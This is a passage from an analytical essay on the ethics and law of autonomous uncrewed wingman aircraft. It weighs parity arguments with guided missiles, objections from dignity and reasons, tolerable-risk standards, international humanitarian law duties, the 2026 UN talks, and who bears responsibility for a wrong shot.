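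Supporters of this version can also answer the complaint that a machine decides whom to kill. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that an autonomous weapon is not an agent and only executes processes for the people who deploy it, much as a guided missile follows its programming. In Wood's hypothetical, an enemy headquarters has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building, while a small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, whose mops or other objects it would mistake for rifles. Wood holds that a commander who sends the drone is still attacking the headquarters, and that the deaths of the misidentified civilians count as foreseen harm, like the deaths a bomb would cause.

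This reasoning works only if people can predict the machine's mistakes, because a commander can't weigh a harm she can't estimate. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) accepts that semi-autonomous weapons can also be unpredictable but expects the problem to be more acute in autonomous ones. A wingman that checks fixed conditions is therefore easier to defend with this reasoning than one whose software learned its behaviour through training.

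A critic can also accept the parity between the wingman and the missile and conclude that both are wrong. MacIntosh discusses the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, who holds that a human should decide close to the moment of killing. Taken strictly, this would rule out the AIM-120. It would also rule out guns, as MacIntosh points out, because nobody can reconsider a shot after firing it. Since hardly anyone accepts that result, most of the dispute is about whether the wingman differs from the missile only in degree.

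### Six weapons, from a guided missile to a wingman with a zone

It is easier to judge this in small steps:

1. Guided missile. The pilot tracks an enemy fighter and must keep the jet's radar on it until the missile hits, as with many older radar-guided missiles. If the pilot turns the radar away, the missile will probably miss.
2. Missile with its own seeker. The pilot tracks the fighter, but the seeker takes over for the last 11 seconds, as in the earlier AIM-120 example.
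3. Missile fired without a lock. The pilot knows that an enemy fighter is somewhere ahead but cannot track it through the jamming. The pilot fires towards the area, and the seeker attacks the first aircraft it finds.
4. Harpy. This Israeli-built drone is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it looks for a target. It listens for radar signals for hours and dives onto a radar of a type it has been programmed to recognise.
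5. Wingman with a named target. The pilot approves an attack on one tracked aircraft. The wingman flies to a good launch position, chooses the moment and fires.
6. Wingman with a zone. A commander permits attacks on enemy fighters in a block of airspace for two hours. The wingman's software looks for fighters there and fires at them.

| Weapon | Has a human picked the target? | Has a human decided that an attack should happen now? | How long can a human stop it? |
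|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Almost until impact |
| Missile with its own seeker | Yes | Yes | Until launch |
| Missile fired without a lock | Yes, but the missile may find another aircraft | Yes | Until launch |
| Harpy | No, only a type of radar | No, only if such a radar transmits | Until launch |
| Wingman with a named target | Yes | Yes | Until the wingman fires, if the link works |
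| Wingman with a zone | No, only a description | No, only if a match appears | Until the wingman fires, if the link works |

A pilot who fires a missile with its own seeker gives up the ability to steer it away from the target in the final seconds. This matters little because the pilot has already chosen the target and not much can change in 11 seconds.

Firing without a lock is a more serious change because the pilot can't direct the missile to the intended enemy. The missile attacks the first aircraft it meets, which may be an airliner even when the missile works perfectly. A missile that the pilot has guided towards a tracked fighter attacks another aircraft only if something goes wrong.

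Nobody needs to have a particular target in mind to launch a Harpy. The people who launch it may not know whether there is a radar in the area. They have decided that it should attack if one transmits, and the drone's sensors determine whether and when one does.

The wingman with a named target reverses this change. It is far more complex than the Harpy, but a human has again picked the target aircraft and decided that the attack should happen now. In these respects it resembles an ordinary AIM-120 shot, so anyone who accepts that shot has good reason to accept the wingman. This reasoning gives much weaker support to a wingman with a zone, which resembles the Harpy more than anything else in the series.

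The Harpy is a weaker starting point for a parity argument. Wood notes that the usual definition of autonomous weapons, which many critics share, covers radar-hunting missiles and many loitering munitions. Someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons is therefore unlikely to accept the Harpy as an unobjectionable example. Those who do accept it may have reasons that don't extend to wingmen. The Harpy targets equipment, and a military radar emits a distinctive signal that makes it easier to identify. A wingman hunting fighters targets aircraft with people inside and often has to identify them from weaker evidence.

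Long use does not make a weapon permissible either. Leveringhaus observes in *Much Ado About Killer Robots* that a landmine could count as an autonomous weapon, since it can blow up anyone who steps on it with no operator involved. Armies used landmines for generations before most countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

Real weapons also fall between these steps. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, wrote that cruise missiles and torpedoes had long had very limited autonomy in how they approached a target, and that this autonomy was steadily increasing. One of his examples was the SLAM-ER, a cruise missile with automatic target recognition. Attacking a chosen target still differs from attacking whatever fits a description, even though there may be no single model at which missiles stop and autonomous weapons begin.

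### Which differences carry moral weight

The time between decision and effect does not matter in itself. MacIntosh gives a reason to prefer an early decision: people may see most clearly what they ought to do before the confusion of battle. They can then sensibly plan not to reconsider. But he accepts that they should reconsider if the facts turn out to be different, for example if many more people would die than they expected.

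A longer delay gives the facts more time to change. In the earlier zone example, a non-hostile aircraft enters every ten hours on average, so the chance that one enters is 18 percent over two hours but only about 0.17 percent during a missile's one-minute flight. A controller who keeps checking the traffic can remove much of this extra risk, as can an expiry time, which many landmines lacked. According to MacIntosh, the mistake with landmines was laying them without any plan to deactivate them, not the absence of a human when they exploded.

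The area searched matters because of who might be in it. A seeker that looks 10 degrees to either side and 15 kilometres ahead covers a wedge of about 39 square kilometres on a map. A square zone 60 kilometres on each side is about 90 times as large. But a zone that size over an empty ocean may be safer than a wedge beside an airport, so this difference, too, is one of degree.

A fire-and-forget missile can select only one target, while four wingmen carrying two missiles each can select eight. If one selection in 200 is wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong shot is 0.5 percent for one missile and about 4 percent for eight. The risk is the same if pilots fire all eight with the same error rate. But a pilot who learns that the first missile has hit an airliner will not fire the second, whereas a software fault could produce the same mistake eight times before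 anyone notices. This supports Roff and Moyes's rule that a weapon needs a new human order before each attack.

The decision whether to fire at all is the hardest to treat as a matter of degree. The seeker of an AIM-120 steers an attack that a human has already begun, so it determines only which object the missile hits. The software of a wingman authorized to fire within a zone also determines whether anyone comes under attack at that moment. There may be good reasons not to attack even a correctly identified enemy. He may be flying home, the mission may already have succeeded, or a ceasefire may be about to begin. A pilot can consider such reasons just before firing a missile, but they can affect the wingman's decision only if the commander thought of them in advance.

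A defender of wingmen can reply that being able to hold fire is an advantage. A launched missile has to come down somewhere, while a wingman that finds no suitable target brings its missiles home. This is a real benefit, but the wingman holds fire only for reasons someone has built into its software or orders.

The ability to recall the weapon clearly favours the wingman. A controller who discovers a mistake ten minutes after takeoff can still call the wingman back, whereas nobody can recall an AIM-120 after launch. This advantage lasts only until the wingman fires, and only while the link works and somebody is watching. MacIntosh adds that a weapon able to receive a recall order is also open to hacking, so in some cases it may be better to leave out the recall function.

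A wingman carries missiles and does not replace them. In an ordinary engagement, a human picks a track and the missile's seeker then picks an object. When a wingman is authorized to fire within a zone, its software picks the track and the seeker does the same job as before. The parity argument therefore compares the wingman with the seeker when it should compare it with the human. People's acceptance of seekers shows that a machine may do the seeker's job, but it doesn't follow that a machine may take over the pilot's job of picking the track.

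### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object even to autonomous weapons that never make a mistake. Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, identifies two claims in their case: that nobody can write moral reasoning down as a set of rules for a machine to follow, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons.

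The second part depends on what acting for a reason requires. On the most common accounts, an agent needs mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of consciousness. A machine without beliefs or desires can make the same movements as a person who spares a civilian out of concern for life or attacks a soldier because he is a threat, but it does not act for those reasons. Purves and his co-authors compare such a machine to a soldier with no conscience who happens to obey every rule. Most of us would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if they behaved perfectly. The three philosophers accept that large enough benefits could outweigh this objection.

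Robillard replies that the objection rests on the incoherent idea that the machine makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. If its decisions are not genuine, the decisions that matter are those of the people who designed and deployed it, and we should ask about their reasons. The AIM-120 supports his point. Its seeker has no reasons for striking a target, but this troubles nobody because the pilot has reasons for firing.

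When a wingman attacks a target that a human has named, the human's reasons explain the shot, as they do with a fire-and-forget missile. When a commander instead authorizes attacks within a zone, her reasons still explain the shot if the software only checks whether her conditions are met, but not if it has to interpret a vague order such as "protect the tanker".

The objection that moral judgment can't be reduced to rules is harder to answer for a wingman authorized to fire within a zone than for a missile. In the weapons-free example, a pilot might understand the airliner's turn away and descent in a way that a rule might not account for. A missile's seeker has the same limitation, but only for seconds after a human has judged the situation.

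Purves and Jenkins have since revised their case. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker concede that the objection from reasons "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for good reasons also cannot act from hatred or revenge. If most soldiers killed for bad reasons, the objection would favour machines.

Instead, they offer an argument that directly addresses long-range weapons. They argue that soldiers may kill one another because of a kind of contract. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who fight by the rules, and in return may attack them. A person can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, which requires understanding what a life is worth. A machine doesn't understand this, so no soldier has given it permission to kill. Nor can an officer pass his own permission on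 to the machine. Similarly, they say, a client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues argue that a long-range missile is acceptable because a person does the targeting. A missile officer aboard a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he makes the decision and can grasp how serious it is. They argue that an autonomous weapon does the targeting itself, so its victims can justly resent the officer who sent it. They believe soldiers would have the same complaint about an enemy who attacked them with trained dogs.

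Skerker and colleagues grant, however, that a simple autonomous weapon is only a means by which a person kills. They object to a future machine that could follow the laws of war at least as well as a human. A wingman that only checks whether a jet left a certain airfield and crossed a certain line seems simple enough to escape the objection. Awkwardly, this means that the wingman becomes more objectionable as engineers make it better at sparing people who should not be attacked. Skerker and colleagues can answer that a very capable machine takes over the task of targeting without gaining the moral understanding that would entitle it to do so. But they do not specify how capable it would have to be, so it may well be unclear whether their objection applies to the next generations of wingmen. They also offer their argument to explain why many people find such weapons grotesque, not as a conclusive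 case against using them.

Both objections concern machines that kill people, so neither applies to a wingman that attacks only cruise missiles and other uncrewed aircraft. Such a wingman can still kill someone by mistake, but that risk is a separate issue from the two objections.

### Respect for the person in the cockpit

A related objection is that letting a machine kill a person violates human dignity, even if that person is a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully attack. The objection has its roots in a 1972 essay by Thomas Nagel, who held that hostile treatment of a person must be aimed at that person as a subject, and must express an attitude that he could recognise as directed at him. Sparrow argues that a machine comes between the two sides, so nobody has really decided whether this particular person should live or die.

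Sparrow (2016) acknowledges in *Robots and Respect* that the objection about disrespect is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, whether using it shows disrespect is largely a matter of convention, as with many insults. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory", so it cannot support a moral difference.

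Long-range air combat makes their reply more convincing. A pilot who fires an AIM-120 from 60 kilometres away sees a symbol on a display and usually never learns who was in the other cockpit. The pilot wants to destroy an aircraft and has no particular interest in whether its crew survives. If respect requires attention to the individual, air forces stopped meeting that requirement long before they had uncrewed wingmen.

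A critic can answer that a little regard is better than none, since the pilot at least knows there is a person in the target and could decide to spare him. Skerker and colleagues argue that the person who kills doesn't need to know the victim's life story, only that he is a human being whose life matters as much as the killer's own. This is fair, but it supports only a modest difference between the two weapons, because a pilot with ten seconds to answer a request to fire is unlikely to spend them thinking about the enemy's humanity.

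MacIntosh argues that even if death by machine is worse in itself, it can still be the lesser evil. He imagines a village about to fall to a murderous army, with an automatic gun as its only defense. He also doubts that death by machine is always worse. Some victims might find it easier to face something impersonal than a human who could show mercy and refuses.

Another difficulty is that few people who appeal to dignity define it. For this reason, the essay *Is There a Right to Use Military Force* calls the argument perhaps more rhetorical than substantial. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) finds that nearly every critique centers on the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, and challenges that idea. Dignity may be a stronger ground for objecting to machines that hunt people on foot, but in air combat beyond visual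 range it does little to distinguish a wingman from the missile it carries.

### Simpson and Müller on tolerable risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) judge robotic weapons mainly by the danger they pose to people nobody has a right to attack. They wrote partly to answer Sparrow's claim that a robot's killings would leave a responsibility gap.

Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame, because preventing the collapse would have been unreasonably expensive. Simpson and Müller think that morality also requires a certain degree of reliability from a weapon, which may be less than perfection. They say it could in principle be permissible to use a robot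 that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

They require that the robots put the other side's non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

Using armed robots may be unfair, since a country that sends them protects its own soldiers while foreign civilians remain in danger. Simpson and Müller answer with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut this to 11 deaths, but only by making the risk five times as high for a million people. Another would cut it to ten deaths by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for everyone else. Lenman and many others object to the first policy because it makes some people worse off for the sake of others. Simpson and Müller would welcome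 the second, even though it is unequal, because everyone is safer. They believe that robots can reduce risk in the same way.

Simpson and Müller name air-to-air combat as one of the most obvious places where a robot could meet their conditions, because non-combatants are rarely there or are easy to identify. Flight 17 and the other shootdowns described earlier show that this is too optimistic. Many of the people at risk from a wingman may be neutral passengers or friendly aircrews, whom their conditions don't mention. The same reasoning should protect these people, especially the passengers, who gain nothing from the war.

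The comparison with an all-human force also has to cover the total risk, not just the risk per shot. If wingmen halve the chance that any one shot hits an airliner, but the air force fires four times as many shots because it has many more armed aircraft, passengers are in twice as much danger as before.

A weapon also has no single level of reliability. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that we should judge a system's reliability for a particular task and user. A wingman might easily meet Simpson and Müller's conditions over an empty ocean but fail them near an air route. Without published error rates for CCA software, outsiders can't tell where a wingman would meet those conditions.

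The requirement to keep risk as low as feasible also affects the choice of authorization scheme. If a pilot has time to check a shot and would catch some of the software's mistakes, a commander who skips the check leaves innocent people in more danger than necessary. If the pilot would approve everything, or is more likely than the software to make a mistake, the requirement gives no reason to insist on the pilot's consent.

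Simpson and Müller do not claim that a weapon is permissible whenever it meets both conditions. Robots might, for example, make it too easy for a government to go to war. But their test is more useful than the parity argument, because it compares wingmen with the crewed fighters they would supplement or replace. How closely a wingman resembles a missile does not determine whether it would make everyone safer or be too dangerous to use.

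### How far the parity argument goes under each scheme

The parity argument works only if most people accept the missile launch used as the comparison, and if using the wingman differs from that launch only in degree. The right missile for comparison depends on the authorization scheme.

| Scheme | Comparable launch | Is that launch widely accepted? | Does the wingman differ only in degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
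| Per-shot consent | An AIM-120 at a tracked target | Yes | Yes |
| Veto, and the pilot has considered the target | An AIM-120 at a tracked target | Yes | Yes |
| Veto, and the pilot has not considered the target | A Harpy | Disputed | Only if the software identifies targets about as reliably |
| Weapons tight, and a human declares each target hostile | An AIM-120 at a tracked target | Yes | Not quite, because nobody has decided to attack that target now |
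| Zone and target class, including crewed aircraft | A Harpy | Disputed | Only if the software identifies targets about as reliably |
| Zone, uncrewed targets only | An automatic defense against missiles | Largely | Yes, if the wingman can recognise uncrewed targets reliably |
| Weapons free | A missile fired without a lock | Only where innocent aircraft are unlikely to be | Yes, but the danger lasts much longer |

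Both premises hold under per-shot consent. A pilot who approves a request without reading it is still at fault, because that is as wrong as firing an AIM-120 from a fighter without looking at the track.

Under a veto scheme, the moral comparison with a missile can change from one target to the next. A shot is much like one the pilot ordered if the pilot looked at the track and deliberately let the countdown run. If jamming or a long queue kept the pilot from looking, no human chose the target, and the AIM-120 is no longer a useful comparison.

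The argument for a zone that includes crewed fighters has to start from the Harpy, so it will not persuade anyone who objects to the Harpy. Even someone who accepts the Harpy may reasonably doubt that software can recognise an enemy fighter as reliably as a receiver recognises a radar signal. A commander who restricts the wingman to uncrewed targets has a much better case, because the comparison is then with automatic missile defenses, and the objections from reasons and dignity do not apply.

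The comparison can also count against a wingman. A pilot who fired a missile without a lock into a busy air route would be reckless. If a wingman under weapons free differs from that missile only in degree, sending the wingman into the same route is also reckless.

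## Legal duties and responsibility for a wrong shot

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, turns some of these moral concerns into legal duties for the people who plan and order attacks. An uncrewed wingman has no legal duties, so after a wrong shot investigators have to ask which person had a duty and whether that person could have carried it out.

### The duties behind an air-to-air shot

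- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions.** Do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.
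- **Presumption of civilian status.** If in doubt, treat an object that normally serves civilians, such as an airliner, as civilian.
- **Suspension.** Call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the civilian harm would be excessive.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains all five duties, but its detailed rules on attacks mainly cover warfare that may affect civilians on land. It separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in air operations. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it accepts many of the same duties as customary law. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

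An enemy fighter is easy to classify once someone has identified it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists fighter jets, tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, so a fighter's legal status is unlikely to change between an order and a shot. Its crew can still gain protection by surrendering, but aircrews have no single agreed signal for surrender, and a wingman 60 kilometres away could easily miss the one a crew uses.

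Proportionality matters when a missile might hit an airliner near the target, or when wreckage could fall on a town. It is less clear how the law treats an airliner that the software might mistake for a fighter. Wood would count the passengers' deaths as foreseen harm, which a commander could weigh against the military gain. Under the ICRC's stricter view, activating an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the commander can reasonably expect civilian objects to trigger it, and such an attack is unlawful however large the gain. The ICRC does not say how likely the mistake must be. In the earlier illustrative zone, the chance of a wrong shot over six hours was about 1.2 percent, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is high enough.

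### Who can perform each duty, and when

A commander's legal duties depend partly on when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but holds that each engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, after which it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. On this view, a commander who opens a zone must judge in advance every shot the wingmen might take there while it stays open. She can do this only if she tightly limits the zone's size, its duration and the permitted targets.

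The overnight commander signed her order by 10 p.m., but it did not take effect until 2 a.m. If the permission starts automatically, nobody checks the facts when the attacks legally begin, whereas a controller who has to open the zone by hand can use four hours of newer information.

| Duty | Per-shot consent | Veto scheme | Weapons tight, weapons free or a zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Pilot, before approving | Pilot, if there is time to look | Commander, by setting the criteria; a controller, if one declares each track hostile |
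| Weigh civilian harm | Pilot, using the commander's briefing | Pilot for targets considered in time; commander for the rest | Commander, for every possible shot |
| Give a possible airliner the benefit of the doubt | Pilot, by refusing or waiting | Pilot, by objecting in time | Commander, by requiring enough evidence of hostility |
| Suspend the attack | Pilot, until launch | Pilot, until launch | Anyone with authority and a working link, until launch |

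Under a layered scheme, the commander has to perform the legal duties in advance for uncrewed targets, while the pilot performs them for each crewed or ambiguous target.

Weapons free is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status because it permits shots at unidentified aircraft. A commander can reconcile the two only if she already has good reason to believe that no civil aircraft will be within reach. A veto scheme has a similar fault, since the aircraft fires if the pilot does not object, even when the target's status is in doubt.

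According to the ICRC, neither advance instructions nor technical features such as automatic deactivation are sufficient precautions by themselves. People must keep gathering information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A commander cannot excuse a missing check on the grounds that the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower method that allowed intervention was feasible, the law may have required the commander to use it.

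This reasoning could make the choice of authorization scheme a legal question. Against a fighter 100 kilometres away, a commander may be able to assign more controllers or order the wingmen to turn away while a pilot checks the target. She may then have to require per-shot consent as a feasible precaution. When a cruise missile is seconds from a tanker, there is no time to get consent, so the same duty may allow automatic fire.

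A controller can do little to suspend an attack after launch. Course corrections that direct the missile toward empty sky might steer it away from an airliner, but only if the missile can accept them and its seeker has not yet locked on.

### What the 2026 talks settled

The ICRC wants new rules because states disagree about what the existing ones require. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Neither rule would stop wingmen from attacking crewed enemy fighters, and negotiators had already dropped the second from the draft. The ICRC's other proposals would restrict wingmen more, especially a rule allowing autonomous weapons only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

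The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair said the report requires control and human judgment and includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Another United Nations transcript shows that he said at an earlier session that the group's description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. A CCA able to choose its own targets might therefore fit the description even if the Air Force always required a pilot's consent. Türkiye said it understands the text to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits a human has already authorized.

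Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had wanted to keep. The report also counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's voting members, a majority. But the convention's members decide by consensus. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the members ended their November conference without a mandate to negotiate a treaty but will keep talking until 2028.

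The Pentagon's manual says that the law of war imposes obligations on persons, not on weapons, and the ICRC likewise holds that people cannot delegate legal judgments to machines. The United States and the ICRC differ mainly over whether states need new binding limits, but existing duties apply to every shot in the meantime.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a wingman's missile destroys a friendly fighter returning with a broken transponder and kills its pilot. The duties above mostly protect civilians, and the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", so on the usual reading, mistakenly killing a friendly pilot is not a war crime. People may still be held responsible for it in several ways.

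**Criminal responsibility** requires proof that a particular person committed an offence with the necessary state of mind. In a friendly-fire case, the offence would usually fall under the country's own military law, such as dereliction of duty or negligent homicide. If the missile had hit an airliner, prosecutors could also consider war crimes charges, but an honest mistake about the target would normally rule out a charge of deliberately attacking civilians.

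**Command responsibility** makes a commander liable for crimes by subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not cover the wingman's actions, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who opens a zone is directly responsible for her own decision. Command responsibility could also apply if she knew that a pilot was recklessly approving shots at airliners and she did nothing to stop it.

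**State responsibility** means that a state answers to other states for its armed forces' breaches of international law, even if no individual is found guilty. If the lost jet belonged to an ally, the ally might have a claim, though NATO members have agreed to waive claims against one another for service members killed on duty. A state can pay without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

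**Professional discipline** covers reprimands, loss of command and removal from flying duties. It requires less proof than a criminal conviction and can address poor judgment that was not a crime. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the US Air Force court-martialled only one person, an officer aboard the radar aircraft, who was acquitted. The Air Force dropped negligent homicide charges against one of the F-15 pilots before trial, but later disqualified both pilots from flying duties for three years.

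### Who answers for the friendly jet

If the wingman's leader approved the track, investigators would ask what a competent pilot would have done with the same display in the same ten seconds. A leader who approved the request without reading it, just after a controller announced that a damaged jet was on its way home, could face discipline and perhaps prosecution. But if the display labeled the track "hostile" and nothing available to the leader suggested otherwise, the fault probably lies with others. Someone may have failed to pass on a warning, or designers may have let the software treat a missing reply as proof of hostility.

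If a commander opened a zone, the leader may never have considered the jet. Investigators would examine what the commander knew when she opened the zone and what she should have expected. If she had checked the flight plans and the jet entered only because damage forced it off its route, she could say that nobody predicted this flight. But damaged aircraft often return by unplanned routes, so a careful commander might have left a safe corridor or required more evidence before a shot. The leader could share the blame if he or she noticed the mistake in time to stop it but didn't.

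Responsibility is hardest to assign when the classifier fails within its tested limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests found it wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 10,000 as hostile. Officials accept that rate and expect wingmen to assess 20,000 friendly aircraft during a war. They should then expect about two wrong labels, with about an 86 percent chance of at least one. The officials could therefore have predicted that the classifier would probably mislabel a friendly jet, although the leader could not have predicted which one.

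They should have to explain why they accepted that number and whether they added other safeguards. If the rate was reasonable and every safeguard worked as planned, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. The answer changes if the tests never included a broken transponder, because nobody had measured the classifier's errors under those conditions. The manufacturer might also be at fault if it hid a known weakness, although American courts often protect contractors that build equipment to approved government specifications.

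### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* argues that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody whom we could fairly blame. The argument runs as follows:

1. A country may fight a war only if it is possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A highly autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commander cannot fully control or predict.
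3. It is unfair to blame the programmers for those choices if they were careful and disclosed the weapon's limits.
4. It is unfair to blame the commander, because her orders did not determine those choices.
5. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody else is responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to control fully but is not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

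The second premise is a much better fit for a wingman that has to interpret a vague order than for one that only checks its commander's fixed conditions. A classifier that learned from examples falls in between, because testers can estimate its error rate but may be unable to predict how it will classify a particular aircraft.

Some critics reject the fourth premise, arguing that a commander who authorizes a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Officers are already held responsible for artillery shells, which may land off target. Sparrow considered this reply but thought that blaming the commander became less fair the more a weapon's own choices determined whom it killed. However, a commander can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict each choice the weapon makes. If she knew the error rate and sent the wingmen into a crowded sky, we can fairly blame her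 for that decision. If nobody gave her a reliable error rate, part of the blame belongs to whoever told her the weapon was ready.

But accepting a risk does not make her guilty of every bad result. When the risk was reasonable, it may be that nobody deserves blame for a death. Simpson and Müller compare such cases to an extraordinary flood destroying a well-built bridge, which suggests that they are not always moral failures. If they are right, the first premise is too strong, at least if "responsible" means "deserving punishment".

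Another reply is that institutions can assign liability beforehand. Workers' compensation schemes, for example, pay injured employees without requiring proof that the employer was careless. A defense ministry could likewise promise to compensate the victims of every wrong shot and name the official who must explain it publicly. This would settle who pays and who answers questions, but not who is guilty, because a signature doesn't make an official deserve punishment for an accident that reasonable care could not have prevented. Institutions can therefore close most of Sparrow's gap, but there may still be some deaths for which nobody is to blame.

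### The pilot as a moral crumple zone

Per-shot consent seems to avoid the responsibility gap because a human decides on every shot, but the pilot may then take the blame for an error made elsewhere. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

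A wingman's leader could easily end up in this position. Suppose the software mistakenly attaches an enemy radar signal to a friendly jet's track, and the display shows only "hostile, 98 percent". The leader has ten seconds, no second sensor and seven more requests waiting. The log will record the leader's approval, and the Air Force can truthfully say that a human made the decision, but the leader had no practical way to discover the error.

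The law gives some protection to a leader who approves a wrong shot, because it judges the decision on the information reasonably available at the time. Investigators can apply the same idea by showing the recorded display to other qualified pilots, mixed in with recordings of valid requests so that the pilots don't know which one was wrong. If nearly all of them approve the shot, punishing the leader would do little to prevent another mistake like it. If most refuse it, the leader's decision is harder to justify.

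This defense should not excuse a pilot who ignored a clear warning, because that pilot had a real chance to prevent the death. Senior officers also can't escape responsibility by blaming the pilot if they assigned eight wingmen to one person after simulator trials had shown that pilots stopped checking at four. An air force that wants a pilot's consent to carry legal weight has to give the pilot enough time and evidence to refuse.

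### Records that could settle the case

A log showing only "request sent" and "request approved" would make the pilot look responsible in almost every case. Investigators would need much more.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| What did the pilot know? | The display exactly as it appeared, radio calls and the time of every tap |
| Did the software follow the right aircraft? | Raw sensor data and the full track, including gaps and merged reports |
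| Whose permission applied? | Every order, renewal and handover, with the time the wingman received it |
| Could anyone have stopped the shot? | The state of the link at both ends and the exact launch time |
| Did the classifier fail within its tested limits? | The software version, its scores for this aircraft and the conditions covered by its tests |
| Who accepted the risk? | A signed approval stating the expected errors and the required safeguards |

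The clocks on the pilot's jet and the wingman must agree closely. If the pilot cancels half a second before the wingman fires, a one-second difference between the clocks could make the records show that the wingman fired first. The wingman should also send its most important records to another aircraft during the flight, in case an enemy shoots it down.

Even a complete record may not explain why a trained classifier chose "hostile". Investigators could run the same version again on the saved sensor data, changing one input at a time. If removing the radar signal changed the label to "unidentified", they would know that this signal had been decisive. They could then check whether it came from the friendly jet. This works only if the air force preserves the exact software and data, so a routine update after the flight could destroy evidence.

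The draft Senate rules would require some of these records in the United States. Removing traceability and explainability from the expert group's text leaves states with less specific international guidance on which records to keep. If a wingman shot down an ally's jet, the ally would also need access to the records, but they could reveal how the wingman identifies aircraft. The two countries could agree before a joint operation to let cleared investigators from both examine the records, because if they wait until after a shootdown, the country that fired will control most of the evidence.
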